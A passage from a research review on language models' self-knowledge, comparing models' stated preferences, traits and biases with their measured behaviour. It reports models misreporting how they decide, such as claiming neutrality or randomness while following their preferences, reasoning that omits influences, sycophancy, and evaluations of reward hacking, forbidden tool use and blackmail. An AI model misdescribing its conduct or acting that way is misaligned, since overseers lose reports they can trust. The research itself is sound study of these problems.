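The third experiment examined preferences that the fine-tuning had not supplied. The researchers wrote 100 new agents, each with a new kind of decision, and had the fine-tuned models make 100 choices for each. None of these agents were in the training data, so a model choosing a cereal for Jean Valjean had to rely on its existing assumptions about his tastes. Before any training on accurate reports, the models' reports correlated with the native weights behind these choices at .46 for GPT-4o and .40 for GPT-4o-mini. After training on reports for the original 100 agents, the correlations rose to .71 and .70.

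| Weights and model | Original model's guess | After fine-tuning on choices | After training on accurate reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instilled, GPT-4o | .10 | .54 | .74 |
| Instilled, GPT-4o-mini | −.01 | .50 | .75 |
| Native, GPT-4o | no control | .46 | .71 |
| Native, GPT-4o-mini | no control | .40 | .70 |

Plunkett and colleagues take the improvement on native weights as evidence that the training made the models better at explaining their behaviour in general. They may be right, but the native figures are much harder to interpret than the instilled ones. A native weight in this experiment is a belief about what a fictional person would want, and most people who buy a vacuum system want strong suction and little noise. A model could therefore report such weights correctly from knowledge of what buyers usually want, without any information about its own choices.

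An answer can correlate highly with a model's weights even if it gets only their signs right. Suppose that a model's native weights for the five vacuum attributes are 60 for suction, −40 for noise, 20 for capacity, 30 for hose reach and 50 for filtration. Someone who knows only that noise is bad and the other attributes are good might answer −50 for noise and 50 for everything else, which correlates with the weights at .91. This approach fails for instilled weights, because they are random and half of them have the opposite sign from what one would expect.

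The original-model control covers only the instilled weights. A comparable test for native weights would need a different predictor, because the original model shares most of those preferences. GPT-4o-mini could serve as that predictor, since it reported weights for the same new agents. If its reports predicted GPT-4o's choices as well as GPT-4o's own reports did, the .46 would not be evidence of self-knowledge. Asking how AI assistants or typical buyers would weigh the attributes would serve the same purpose. Plunkett and colleagues report neither comparison.

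*JudgeProfile* (2026), which fits attribute weights to language models that judge texts, gives a rough idea of what a cross-model baseline might achieve. Two estimates of the same judge's weights, each from half of its data, correlated at .91 to .99. Weights from different judges correlated at .61 on average. If models agree about vacuum systems and cereals as much as they do about texts, one model's measured weights would predict another's better than GPT-4o's untrained reports predicted its own (.46). The tasks differ a lot, so this is only a hint that .46 is low for weights that common sense could supply.

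The wording of the question may partly explain the low figure. The prompt asks how heavily the model weighted each attribute from −100 to 100, but doesn't explain that a negative number means less is better. A model might answer 40 for noise, meaning that noise mattered a fair amount. In the invented case above, getting every size right but giving noise a positive sign would cut the correlation from 1 to .40. The training examples included many negative weights, so training on them would have taught the convention and raised the native scores without adding any self-knowledge. But the wording can't fully explain the low figure, because the models must have used negative numbers sensibly when reporting the instilled weights. Those weights were random, so reports that ignored direction would have correlated with them at about zero.

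The instilled scores are higher than the native ones by .08 and .10 before the training on reports, and by .03 and .05 after it. These differences are small, and the correlations differ in noise and in opportunities for guessing, so any conclusion about the origin of a preference depends heavily on the missing control. The method, which Atkinson and colleagues have since extended, is well suited to answering the question.

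### Weights behind medical decisions

Preferences that a model applies when answering as itself, without a fictional buyer, are a better test of native weights. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, looked for such preferences in medical diagnosis. They gave models case descriptions for four problems (structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants). For each case, a model estimated the probability p that the patient had the condition. In a separate query, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision. The models included GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, and none was specially trained for the study.

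The researchers then looked for the costs that best explained the decisions. If a false alarm costs c_FP, a missed illness c_FN and a deferral c_defer, then the expected cost is

- (1 − p) × c_FP for diagnosing the condition,
- p × c_FN for ruling it out,
- c_defer for deferring.

The analysis assumes that a model is more likely to take an action the lower its expected loss. It can recover only the ratios of the losses, which are also easy to ask the model about. A model that rates a missed illness as ten times as bad as a false alarm should, if it can't defer, diagnose whenever the probability of illness p is above 1/11, or about 9%. If it starts to diagnose only at 25%, its decisions imply a ratio of 3.

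When Yamin and colleagues asked the models for their ratios, all of them overstated how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm, relative to what their decisions implied. They also measured how often a model's decision matched the one implied by its reported ratio and its own probability estimate. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the reported ratio matched 24% of decisions, while a ratio fitted to its decisions matched 82%. The corresponding figures were 58% and 75% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 41% and 73% for DeepSeek-R1, and 55% and 61% for Llama-4 Scout. Asking for the ratio in a specific case instead of for the whole problem slightly improved the match for Llama and worsened it for DeepSeek.

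The comparison favours the fitted costs, because the researchers chose them to match those decisions. Under the ordinary prompt, some models also deferred almost every case, so a report that failed to predict this would miss most decisions even if its ratio of missed illnesses to false alarms was about right. When the researchers added a probability estimate to the prompt, even the model's own, the models became more decisive and their implied cost of deferring rose, so a single reported ratio cannot be correct under both prompts.

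The models' descriptions gave much more weight to the risk of missing an illness than their choices did. As with the written reasoning that Zeng and colleagues examined, the descriptions fit a sensible professional better than they fit the models. Plunkett's models could answer from common sense because the fictional buyers' preferences followed it fairly closely, but here the plausible answer was wrong.

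### When two sets of choices agree

Most research on stated preferences asks a model which of two things it prefers, then checks whether its later conduct fits. This is less demanding than asking it to report a weight. A match is weak evidence of self-knowledge because both answers may come from the same training, as with the grammar judgements that Song and colleagues studied. A model that has picked up favourable associations with a medical charity will probably name it both when asked which charity it prefers and when a user asks where to donate. The model would show self-knowledge by describing how it chooses, such as "I steer users towards medical charities", or by correctly estimating how often it does so.

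*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of such agreement. The researchers, working at the UK AI Security Institute, asked five unnamed models about 72 entities that could receive donations. Each model chose between the two entities in every possible pair (2,556 in all) five times, and the researchers converted the results into ratings with the Elo system used for chess players. Each model also ranked 36 of the entities directly. The two rankings correlated at .91 or .92 in every model. The models could also rank the entities alphabetically when asked, and that order was unrelated to their preferences, so they were not just repeating a default list.

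In new conversations, the models advised a user which of two entities to support. The ratings based on this advice correlated with the preference ratings at .94 to .98. When the models divided a hypothetical $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlations were .80 to .91. These are higher than the correlations between reported and measured weights in the experiments with fictional buyers, which were at most .75, but the questions are also far more alike. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" call for almost the same answer, especially as the prompt for advice included a statement that the decision was subjective.

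The less a behavior resembled the original question, the harder it was to predict. All five models more often refused to give donation advice when the entities ranked low in their preferences, with correlations of .57 to .83. On a reading test in which correct answers would supposedly earn money for an entity, two models did better for entities they preferred, but by less than one percentage point. A third tended to do better for entities it preferred less, and the other two showed no reliable relationship. Slama and colleagues found no effect on harder tasks that required web searches or computer security skills, though they tested only ten entities per model on these tasks and could have missed a small effect.

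The models also gave reasons for their refusals, which are closer to self-reports. One model justified 87–94% of its refusals by saying that it had to stay neutral, whichever entities were involved. That explanation was misleading, because the model's preferences predicted its behavior well, and it refused more often when it liked the entities less.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' preferences affect choices that are meant to be random. Models rated 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, they were asked to pick one of two activities for a group of friends completely at random. Random picks should be unrelated to the ratings, but GPT-5.5's ratings had a correlation of .82 with how often it picked each activity. When it could use a clock as a source of random numbers, the correlation was still .53, because it often decided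 which activity a number stood for only after seeing the number. A coin-flip tool left less room for this and reduced the correlation to .14.

Claude Opus 4.7 did the same in one trial with the clock. It had rated climbing Mount Baldy at 73 and bottle service at a nightclub at 20.5. When an even number came up, it decided that even meant Mount Baldy. It switched to a different rule when the first would have sent the group to the nightclub, and again picked Mount Baldy. The models that Betley and colleagues examined mostly presented their picks as random. However, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias in this experiment at their highest reasoning setting, so what they said about their picks there may well have been true.

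The ratings may partly reflect what a model thinks is good for the user. Betley and colleagues collected separate ratings of user welfare and found that the stated preferences usually explained the choices better, but the two sets of ratings were too closely related for a firm conclusion. Either way, GPT-5.5's ratings predicted its choices very well, but its description of how it chose was wrong. An auditor who asked only for the ratings would have credited the model with much better self-knowledge than one who asked how it chose.

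### Preferences that do not affect effort

One might expect a model to work harder for outcomes it consistently prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving certain numbers of lives of different nationalities or species, or enacting different policies. From these choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, with a higher number meaning that the model is more likely to choose that outcome over another. The utilities predicted choices not used in the estimate with 94.4% accuracy on average.

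Some of these preferences were probably not trained deliberately. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post summarising the study, reports that models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more highly than people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims more highly than Christians. The preferences were also broadly similar across models, which again makes it hard to tell what any one model could know specifically about itself.

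The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, the sponsor would bring about an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Three judge models compared the texts without knowing which outcome each was written for. Texts written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%, so the promised outcome made little or no difference. The models could have written better texts, since urging them to work hard produced the better text 76.8% of the time, and calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" did so 61.2% of the time.

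The models did write worse when winning would fund something plainly harmful. Those texts beat ones written with no cause attached only 40.5% of the time. The researchers chose these causes because developers had probably trained the models to oppose them. A deliberately trained aversion thus affected the quality of the work, while the models' own rankings did not. However, a harmful cause is also a much stronger cue than the difference between two acceptable ones.

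The result depends on the models taking the competition seriously. In a discussion of *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, one reader pointed out that an essay task with human lives at stake is hard to make realistic. The reply was that stronger cues would let the models infer what the experimenters wanted to see. This is a fair defence of the design, but it leaves open whether a more believable incentive would work. The experiment does establish that a model's choices between outcomes can be almost perfectly predictable without indicating how hard it will work for them. Even a model that knew its rankings completely would be wrong to infer from them that it writes better essays for the causes it favours.

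Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, found a similar limit in games where private gain competes with the interests of others or the environment. They used 15 standard economic tests to measure how much weight language models gave each. Those measurements did not consistently predict how the models played, even though a statistical model fitted to play in one game had some success in predicting play in the others. The models' behaviour was therefore consistent enough to predict, but the tests, which isolate one concern at a time, do not seem to have captured how the models trade these concerns off when they conflict.

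### The form of the question

The measured gap between stated and revealed preferences also depends on which answers a model is allowed to give. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared three ways of asking 24 models about 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. These values come from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI have published, so the developers wanted models to hold them, but it is less likely that anyone intended the order in which a model ranks them.

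For stated preferences, the models compared the values in the abstract, two at a time. For revealed preferences, they chose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas where the values conflicted. The researchers ranked the 16 values from each set of answers and correlated the two rankings.

When the models had to pick a side in both the abstract comparisons and the dilemmas, agreement between the two varied widely from model to model. For Llama-3.1-405B the correlation was about .2. The researchers then allowed the models to answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons only, and left those answers out of the ranking. Llama's correlation rose to about .7, and the correlation rose for most other models too. When the researchers also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

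The same model's stated priorities can therefore seem to predict its choices fairly well or not at all, depending on whether it may decline to choose. Mahajan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the removal of weak preferences. A model forced to choose between privacy and creativity in the abstract may pick almost arbitrarily, so there is no reason to expect that pick to match its behavior. But the models gave neutral answers in at least 48% of the abstract comparisons, and some did so in all of them, so the better correlations rest only on the remaining comparisons. The correlation collapsed in the last condition for a similar reason. So many answers in the dilemmas were neutral that too few choices remained to produce a stable ranking, and a low correlation there is little evidence about whether the stated ranking was right.

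The question format also changed which models looked best. More capable models showed closer agreement between stated and revealed rankings when neutral answers were allowed only in the abstract comparisons (a correlation of .58 across 16 models), but not when both parts forced a choice.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. In many models, and consistently in the Claude models, this moved choices further from the stated ranking. The reminder should have changed little if a model had described its priorities accurately, and should have moved its choices closer to the ranking if it had described priorities that it failed to apply.

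## Describing one's own traits and biases

A model asked whether it is cautious has to describe how it behaves in general, without options to compare or a single prompt to simulate. Researchers usually ask such questions with a psychological questionnaire. The model rates, from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 7, how much it agrees with statements such as "I am quick to express an opinion". For some statements, agreement indicates less of the trait, and researchers reverse those ratings so that a model can't get a high score by agreeing with everything. The model's score for the trait is the average of its ratings after any reversals.

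Researchers can compare these scores with behaviour across models, by checking whether those that rate themselves as more cautious behave more cautiously, or within one model, by checking whether its behaviour best fits the statements it agrees with most. The comparison across models works only if all the models use the scale alike, which is hard to achieve because each model rates its own caution without information about how cautious the others are. The comparison within a model avoids that problem, but a model may do well on it from general knowledge alone, since almost every assistant is more polite than rude.

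Many of these studies use questionnaires written for people. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) measured self-regulation and the "Big Five" personality traits, which include agreeableness and neuroticism, and tested whether they predicted how models behaved in a set of tasks. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction one would expect in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This could mean that models describe themselves badly, or that agreeableness and neuroticism are the wrong words for the ways in which models differ.

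### A questionnaire made for models

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tried to remove that ambiguity by asking only about things language models are known to do. The questionnaire started from 12 candidate dimensions, including sycophancy, refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested material. Each dimension had 20 statements to rate and five short scenarios with four possible responses, for a total of 300 items. Contreras gave every item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers, each time in a new conversation.

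A factor analysis then grouped statements whose ratings rose and fell together across models. This left 100 statements in five groups, which replaced the original 12 dimensions. To measure behavior, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests that gave models a chance to show these traits, and collected five replies to each request from every model. Three language models rated all 2,500 replies, and a panel of 151 people rated 300 of them.

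| Trait | A high score means | Self-report and human ratings (r) | Human and model ratings (r) | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapts to the user, engages | .18 | .59 | .47 |
| Deference | stays in scope, withholds judgement | −.10 | .25 | .31 |
| Guardedness | refuses ambiguous requests | −.14 | .63 | .62 |
| Boldness | original, opinionated | .10 | .55 | .50 |
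| Verbosity | adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | .40 | .53 | .31 |

The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was .09, with a 95% interval from −.07 to .18. Noisy ratings can't explain a figure that low, because a perfect self-report could still have reached a correlation of about .55 on verbosity and .78 on guardedness (roughly the square root of the ratings' reliability). Raters saw stable differences between models in guardedness, but the self-reports didn't reflect them at all. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

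Verbosity is the partial exception, with a correlation of .40, about 71% of the ceiling. With 25 models, though, the interval includes zero, and Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of that size would take about 50. Models that described themselves as wordy did not reliably write more words (r = .12), but they were somewhat more likely to end with an offer of further help (r = .35).

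On responsiveness, the models' self-reports correlated .53 with ratings by other language models but only .18 with ratings by people. The difference survived controls for length and formatting, though it rests on a single test with p = .042. If it holds up, researchers who used only model judges would conclude that models know how responsive they are. The self-reports and the model judges' ratings may both reflect an idea of a good assistant that human readers don't apply.

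### Why stable answers can be wrong

This questionnaire is excellent by the usual internal standards. When Contreras repeated it, the models' scores correlated with their earlier ones at .965 or more, and their answers to statements about the same trait were closely consistent. Psychologists want both properties, because an unstable measure can't predict anything. But stability only sets an upper limit on accuracy. A model that has learned to call itself careful will agree with "careful" statements all 30 times, whether or not it is careful when a user asks for something ambiguous.

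Models also differ consistently in how they describe themselves, and developers may have caused these differences by training on different example dialogues. That training does not require a model's description of itself to match its behavior.

The stability also depended on the form of the question. Contreras compared the rated statements with the short scenarios written for the same 12 dimensions, and the two kinds of self-report ranked the models in unrelated orders (average r = −.07). A model might rate itself as readily agreeing with users and then, in a scenario, pick the response that disagrees. Contreras acknowledges that this suggests a limit to the main finding. Models may answer rating scales differently from how they respond in ordinary chat, and they might do better if questioned in another format.

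### Ratings and recommendations

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues at Google (2026) tried to match the questions a model is asked about itself more closely to the behavior they are compared with. They took statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness from human questionnaires and rewrote them as claims about the advice a model gives. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a statement that the model recommends doing this. They kept 155 statements and had a language model write up to 16 dilemmas for each. Each dilemma offered one action that fitted the statement and one that went against it. Three people checked every dilemma, and ten others chose the action they preferred.

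The 25 models rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. They also answered each dilemma 20 times, and each answer had to recommend one of the two actions in at most two sentences. In one dilemma, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and has not checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 recommended booking it, while all ten people preferred to wait.

Taubenfeld and colleagues compared models' self-ratings with their recommendations only on dilemmas that divided people, since a model may follow an obvious social norm whatever its own leanings. Every model rated itself in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a rating of 3 out of 7 and a rate of 55% are on different scales. A model can disagree with acting on impulse in general and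 still favour it in slightly more than half of a set of finely balanced dilemmas. The ratings also often failed to predict which models were more impulsive, empathetic or assertive than others, which is stronger evidence of a mismatch because comparing models in this way doesn't require ratings and recommendations to share a scale.

Taubenfeld and colleagues also tested within each model whether its advice better matched the statements it agreed with more strongly. The relationship was inconsistent, and for several traits it was negative, meaning that stronger agreement went with less of the matching advice. They interpret the negative slopes as a sign that the ratings don't predict behaviour, rather than as a stable reversal. Some of the weakness may be noise, because each statement had at most 16 dilemmas, and fewer after the divided ones were picked out. Even so, this failure is harder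 to excuse than the one across models, because the task required no information about other models and the statements described almost exactly the advice that the dilemmas called for.

### Biases that models disavow

Studies of social bias usually contrast a model's statements about a group with how it treats members of that group. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models trained to follow human values, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. On existing tests, GPT-4 looked almost unbiased. When a question about two people gave too little information to answer, it correctly said so 98% of the time, and it overwhelmingly rejected statements such as "women are bad at managing people".

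The researchers then adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair groups with good or bad words. Their version gives the model a list of words and asks it to write one of two group labels beside each. With the names Julia and Ben and a mixture of wedding and office words, the score is

bias = (share of Julia's words that concern weddings) + (share of Ben's words that concern the office) − 1.

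A score of 1 means a completely stereotyped split, and 0 means no association. In one example, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black", which scores 1. Bai and colleagues tested 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health and found bias in 19 of them. Across about 33,600 prompts, the average score was significantly above zero (t = 76.39). The t value is so large mostly because there were so many prompts. Dividing it by the square root of the number of prompts gives an average bias of about 0.42 standard deviations, a moderate effect.

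In a second test, the model wrote short profiles of two people and then assigned them to different roles, such as leading a workshop on weddings or one on management. GPT-4 tended to assign Julia to the wedding workshop and Ben to the management one. It was also more likely to suggest a Black candidate for a secretarial job and a white candidate for an executive one. The effect was smaller in this test (t = 36.25 over about 26,500 decisions). If each decision counts as a single outcome, roughly 61% of the decisions were stereotyped, compared with 50% for an unbiased model.

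GPT-4's word lists helped predict its decisions. The odds of a discriminatory decision rose by a factor of about 2.7 as the association score went from 0 to 1. But the researchers put both tasks in one prompt for this analysis, so a stereotyped word list could have influenced the decision that followed it.

Later work finds the same kind of association in other models. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* applies the word test to medical subjects and reports an average score of 0.38, with 0.45 for ChatGPT-4o and 0.22 for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning before answering reduces some of this bias. An accurate self-description would therefore have to specify whether the model reasons before answering.

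None of this directly shows that models are wrong about themselves. A model that rejects "women are bad at managing people" is making a claim about women. It could still report correctly that it gives Ben the management workshop more often than Julia. To test self-knowledge, researchers would have to ask for that report, and the standard explicit tests don't. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) comes a little closer, because it has models reflect on the associations they produced in the implicit task. All the models it tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, showed little stereotyping when reflecting and a good deal in the task itself.

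Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 review its own answers, and it largely missed the bias in them. But in *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its word associations when asked that question. The wording of the request or the version of the model may explain the difference. In both cases the model was reading its own output, so neither answer is a self-report. A model asked whether it could be wrong may also find fault with an unbiased list of associations.

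### Deciding as if one did not know

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) describes a more direct way to test whether a model can predict how a bias affects its decisions. The researchers asked a model to give the answer it would have given without knowing a person's race and gender. Researchers can check that answer by deleting the information and asking a fresh copy of the model, which isn't possible with people.

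They used 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, where "yes" always favoured the person. Combining two genders with four racial groups gave 520 prompts. The researchers also wrote a blinded version of each decision that mentioned neither. They scored each answer as

log[P(yes) / P(no)],

so a difference of 0 between two answers means that the model was equally inclined to say yes both times. A difference of 1.34 would move an even chance to 79%, and one of 3.85 would move it to 98%. The table gives the average distance between each kind of answer and the blinded copy's answer, ignoring direction.

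| What the model had to do | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide as usual, knowing race and gender | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Decide without discriminating | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as it would have if it didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Decide from a redacted version placed later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Self-prediction, in the fourth row, is the worst in the table. Both models would have predicted their blinded decisions better by leaving their biased answers unchanged. When asked what it would have decided without the information, Qwen also became much more likely to answer yes, including in cases where its blinded copy answered no.

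The scale exaggerates some of these errors. Moving from 5 to 14 raises the probability of "yes" from 99.3% to almost exactly 100%, which changes nothing for the applicant. But the models sometimes reversed a bias. In a scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 favoured male applicants by 0.67, but when it tried to answer as if their gender were unknown, it disadvantaged them by 1.95.

The instructions reduced some of the average differences between racial groups and between men and women, but they also moved the answers further from the blinded ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose the blinded answer is −2, and the model usually answers −1 for women and −2 for men. If it answers +4 for everyone when asked to imagine not knowing the person's sex, the gap between men and women disappears, but every answer is now 6 away from the one it gives when it actually doesn't know.

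Binder and colleagues' idea of self-simulation may explain the failure. The model would have to compute its reply to a prompt without the race and gender while both are still in its context and affecting the computation. Supplying a redacted version in the same conversation didn't solve this. The biasing information remained earlier in the text, and the model's answers were still much further from the blinded ones than its usual answers were.

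Actually consulting a blinded copy worked much better. Christian and Mazor let the models send a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves, and then tested how they used a correctly blinded copy's answer. The models mostly adopted it, and their decisions no longer differed significantly by race or gender. But when the models were asked to answer as if they didn't know the person's race or gender, and could choose whether to consult a copy, GPT-4.1 did so in only 35% of cases and Qwen in 8%. Qwen's redacted prompts also often revealed the person's gender through pronouns.

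The researchers ran a similar experiment on 60 personal disputes, such as one between roommates about washing up. The model read both sides and chose one, and the researchers changed only the labels showing which side was the user's. Qwen favoured the user in every dispute. GPT-4.1 favoured the user on average, by 9.34 on the same logarithmic scale. When told not to be sycophantic, GPT-4.1 overcorrected and favoured the other party by 5.94, so it evidently couldn't judge how strong its bias was.

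Here, too, the models mostly accepted a blinded copy's verdict, but they did so more often when it favoured the user (83% against 76% for GPT-4.1). Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, but the evidence doesn't require that. The user's stake was still in the conversation and could have kept biasing the final answer towards the user, even when the copy's verdict went the other way. That bias could lead a model to override good evidence even if the model had no information about the bias.

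The study tested only two models, one of them small, and limited both to one-word answers. Models that reason at length might reconstruct their blinded decisions more accurately. Christian and Mazor expect little improvement with scale because they think a more capable model also has a more complicated self to simulate.

### Influences missing from written reasoning

A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). This made the models more likely to choose (A) on new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons. Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in models trained to reason at length, which often used a hint in the prompt without mentioning it.

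*Lie to Me* (2026) repeats Chen and colleagues' six kinds of hint. In one, a Stanford professor favours an answer. In another, the model supposedly gave that answer in an earlier conversation. In a third, the answer supposedly comes from unauthorised access to the answer key. For each question, all the hints point to the same randomly chosen wrong option, so the researchers can compare their influence fairly. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) found that some hints were stronger than others. Its models were most likely to rationalise when asked to explain an answer already filled in for them, and they often resisted an answer marked as correct in the prompt's metadata.

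A model that doesn't mention an influence on its answer may still be able to report it. A user who asks a chemistry question wants an answer about chemistry, and a model that gives one without mentioning a professor's hint in the prompt hasn't denied that the hint influenced it. The omission matters to anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning, but it is weak evidence about self-knowledge until someone asks the model about the hint. The researcher has to run the question without the hint to establish that it changed the answer, and then ask the model whether it did.

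*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests whether models will acknowledge an influence on their replies. The researchers inserted a fragment into a model's reasoning with an instruction to leave something out of its reply, such as any mention of Einstein. The justification was alarming in some fragments (hatred of humans) and mild in others (that pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name). The inserted text altered the replies, but the models did not acknowledge its influence.

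The mild fragments are more useful for judging self-knowledge, because a model has little reason to conceal them. It also matters whether the model still has access to its earlier reasoning when questioned. Many chat systems delete that reasoning between turns, which removes the most obvious record of what influenced the model.

Asking models in advance avoids the problem of lost records. Zeng and colleagues did this by asking whether an edit to a prompt would change the answer. The models scored low, which suggests that they often can't identify an influence even when asked only about that influence.

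### Ignorance or a trained self-description

A wrong self-description, like a flat answer of "0%", may reflect missing information or a favourable answer learned in post-training. There is fairly good evidence that models learn such answers. In *The Personality Illusion*, post-trained models reported more openness, agreeableness and self-regulation, and less neuroticism, than models that had only been pretrained. Contreras also cites an experiment by Salecha and colleagues (2024) in which models' answers moved towards the socially desirable end by up to 1.2 standard deviations as the models answered more of a questionnaire. Later questions give a model more signs that someone is assessing it, but no new information about its conduct. Blandfort and Pawar have since measured how far first-person answers lean in the model's favour when the question is about rates.

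Favourable self-descriptions don't fully explain the near-zero correlations that Contreras found. If training had raised every model's self-rating by the same amount, the correlations would not have fallen. Either the models have little information about how they compare with one another, or each developer has trained a different self-description and those differences have little to do with how the models behave.

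Traits with no obviously flattering answer help to separate these possibilities. Models have no obvious reason to hide how long their replies are, yet their self-rated verbosity barely tracked word count. Their self-rated boldness matched human ratings no better. Contreras suggests that self-ratings of guardedness were so inaccurate because post-training rewards caution, so models call themselves careful however they behave. That may be true of some models, but Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than people found it. Developers also train models to avoid needless refusals, so "not guarded" can be a flattering answer too. Almost any error on such a trait can therefore be explained as flattery after the fact.

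The self-blinding results point more towards ignorance. The models were told to reproduce a particular decision and could have come closer by changing nothing. Instead they overcorrected, sometimes into the opposite bias, as one would expect from a system that has learned to correct for race and gender but has no measure of how much they affected its decision.

The two explanations are compatible, and probably both apply. Post-training teaches a model to describe itself as a careful, fair and helpful assistant, and a model with little information about its own conduct can't correct that description. But the two explanations call for different remedies. If a model has the information and has only learned to answer favourably, rewarding candid answers should lead it to report that information. If it lacks the information, rewarding candour would replace a flattering description with a modest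 one that is no better at predicting which applicants the model turns down.

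## Predicting rates of behaviour across situations

A trait rating is a vague prediction. "I tend to be cautious" could be true of a model that takes the risky option 5% or 40% of the time. Someone deciding whether to deploy a model needs to know the actual rate and the situations in which it is highest. In a study published in September 2026, Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict those rates. They then reworded the question so that it was no longer about the model answering it, and checked whether the predictions got worse.

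### Nine evaluations, twelve model entries

Each evaluation measures how often a model shows a behaviour in different conditions, such as exam subjects. The score for a set of predictions is its correlation with the measured rates.

| Evaluation | Behaviour | What changes between conditions | Conditions scored per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscrimEval | favours or disfavours an applicant relative to a 40-year-old white man | type of decision, applicant's group | 33 |
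| PropensityBench | uses a forbidden tool under growing pressure | task | 10 |
| Capability | answers exam questions correctly | subject | 23 |
| Sycophancy | drops a correct answer when the user disagrees | subject | 23 |
| Reward hacking | picks an answer it believes wrong because it earns more points | subject | 23 |
| τ² policy | as an airline agent, makes a change that the airline's rules forbid | task | 7 |
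| τ² transfer | as the same agent, hands the customer to a human | task | 7 |
| MASK | asserts something it doesn't believe | topic, type of pressure | 9 |
| Agentic misalignment | blackmails, leaks secrets or lets someone die | scenario, goal, threat | 24 |

The twelve entries come from six laboratories. Six entries are small or mid-sized models, including Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The other six are three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each entered twice: once with reasoning off and once with a little reasoning.

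Blandfort and Pawar chose the wording of their questions on one set of conditions and scored the predictions on another. Before scoring, they wrote down 13 expected outcomes, of which nine held as stated, one held partly and three failed. They used no agentic misalignment conditions to choose the wording, so that behaviour served as a check on the rest.

Sycophancy and discrimination are clear examples of tendencies that developers did not target in training. Developers do train models against blackmail and misuse, so the rates measured in those evaluations are closer to a measure of how often deliberate training fails.

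### Llama's sycophancy

The sycophancy evaluation uses MMLU, a public set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Llama-3.3-70B answers 20 questions in a subject, and after each answer the user insists that a different option is right. Only questions that Llama first answered correctly count. For example, if it got 16 law questions right and then gave up 4 of those answers, its sycophancy rate for law would be 25%.

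In a separate conversation, the researchers describe this situation, name the subject and ask in how many of 100 such cases Llama would change its answer. Llama answered zero for all 34 subjects used for tuning, which counts as a correlation of 0. Rewording the question in bureaucratic, casual or slang English produced either more zeros or answers that barely varied and didn't follow the measured rates.

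The researchers then showed Llama each exam question with the user's objection, asked for a prediction on that one question, and averaged the 20 predictions for each subject. These averages correlated .35 with Llama's measured rates. The predictions therefore contained some information about the subjects in which Llama would give in, which the general question had failed to bring out. That information might be about Llama in particular or about which exam questions are hard for any language model.

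### Adding information and removing the self

The main comparisons average the correlation over 93 combinations of model and evaluation, though the two rows that use measured history cover slightly fewer.

| Who predicts, and about whom | What the predictor sees | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | a description of the situation | .04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | the same description | .16 |
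| The model, about itself | its own measured rates in other conditions | .19 |
| An outside analyst model, about the model | the same measured rates | .28 |
| The model, about itself | the exact test items | .24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | the exact test items | .28 |
| Other models, each about itself, averaged | the exact test items | .35 |
| No one (average of other models' measured rates) | – | .53 |

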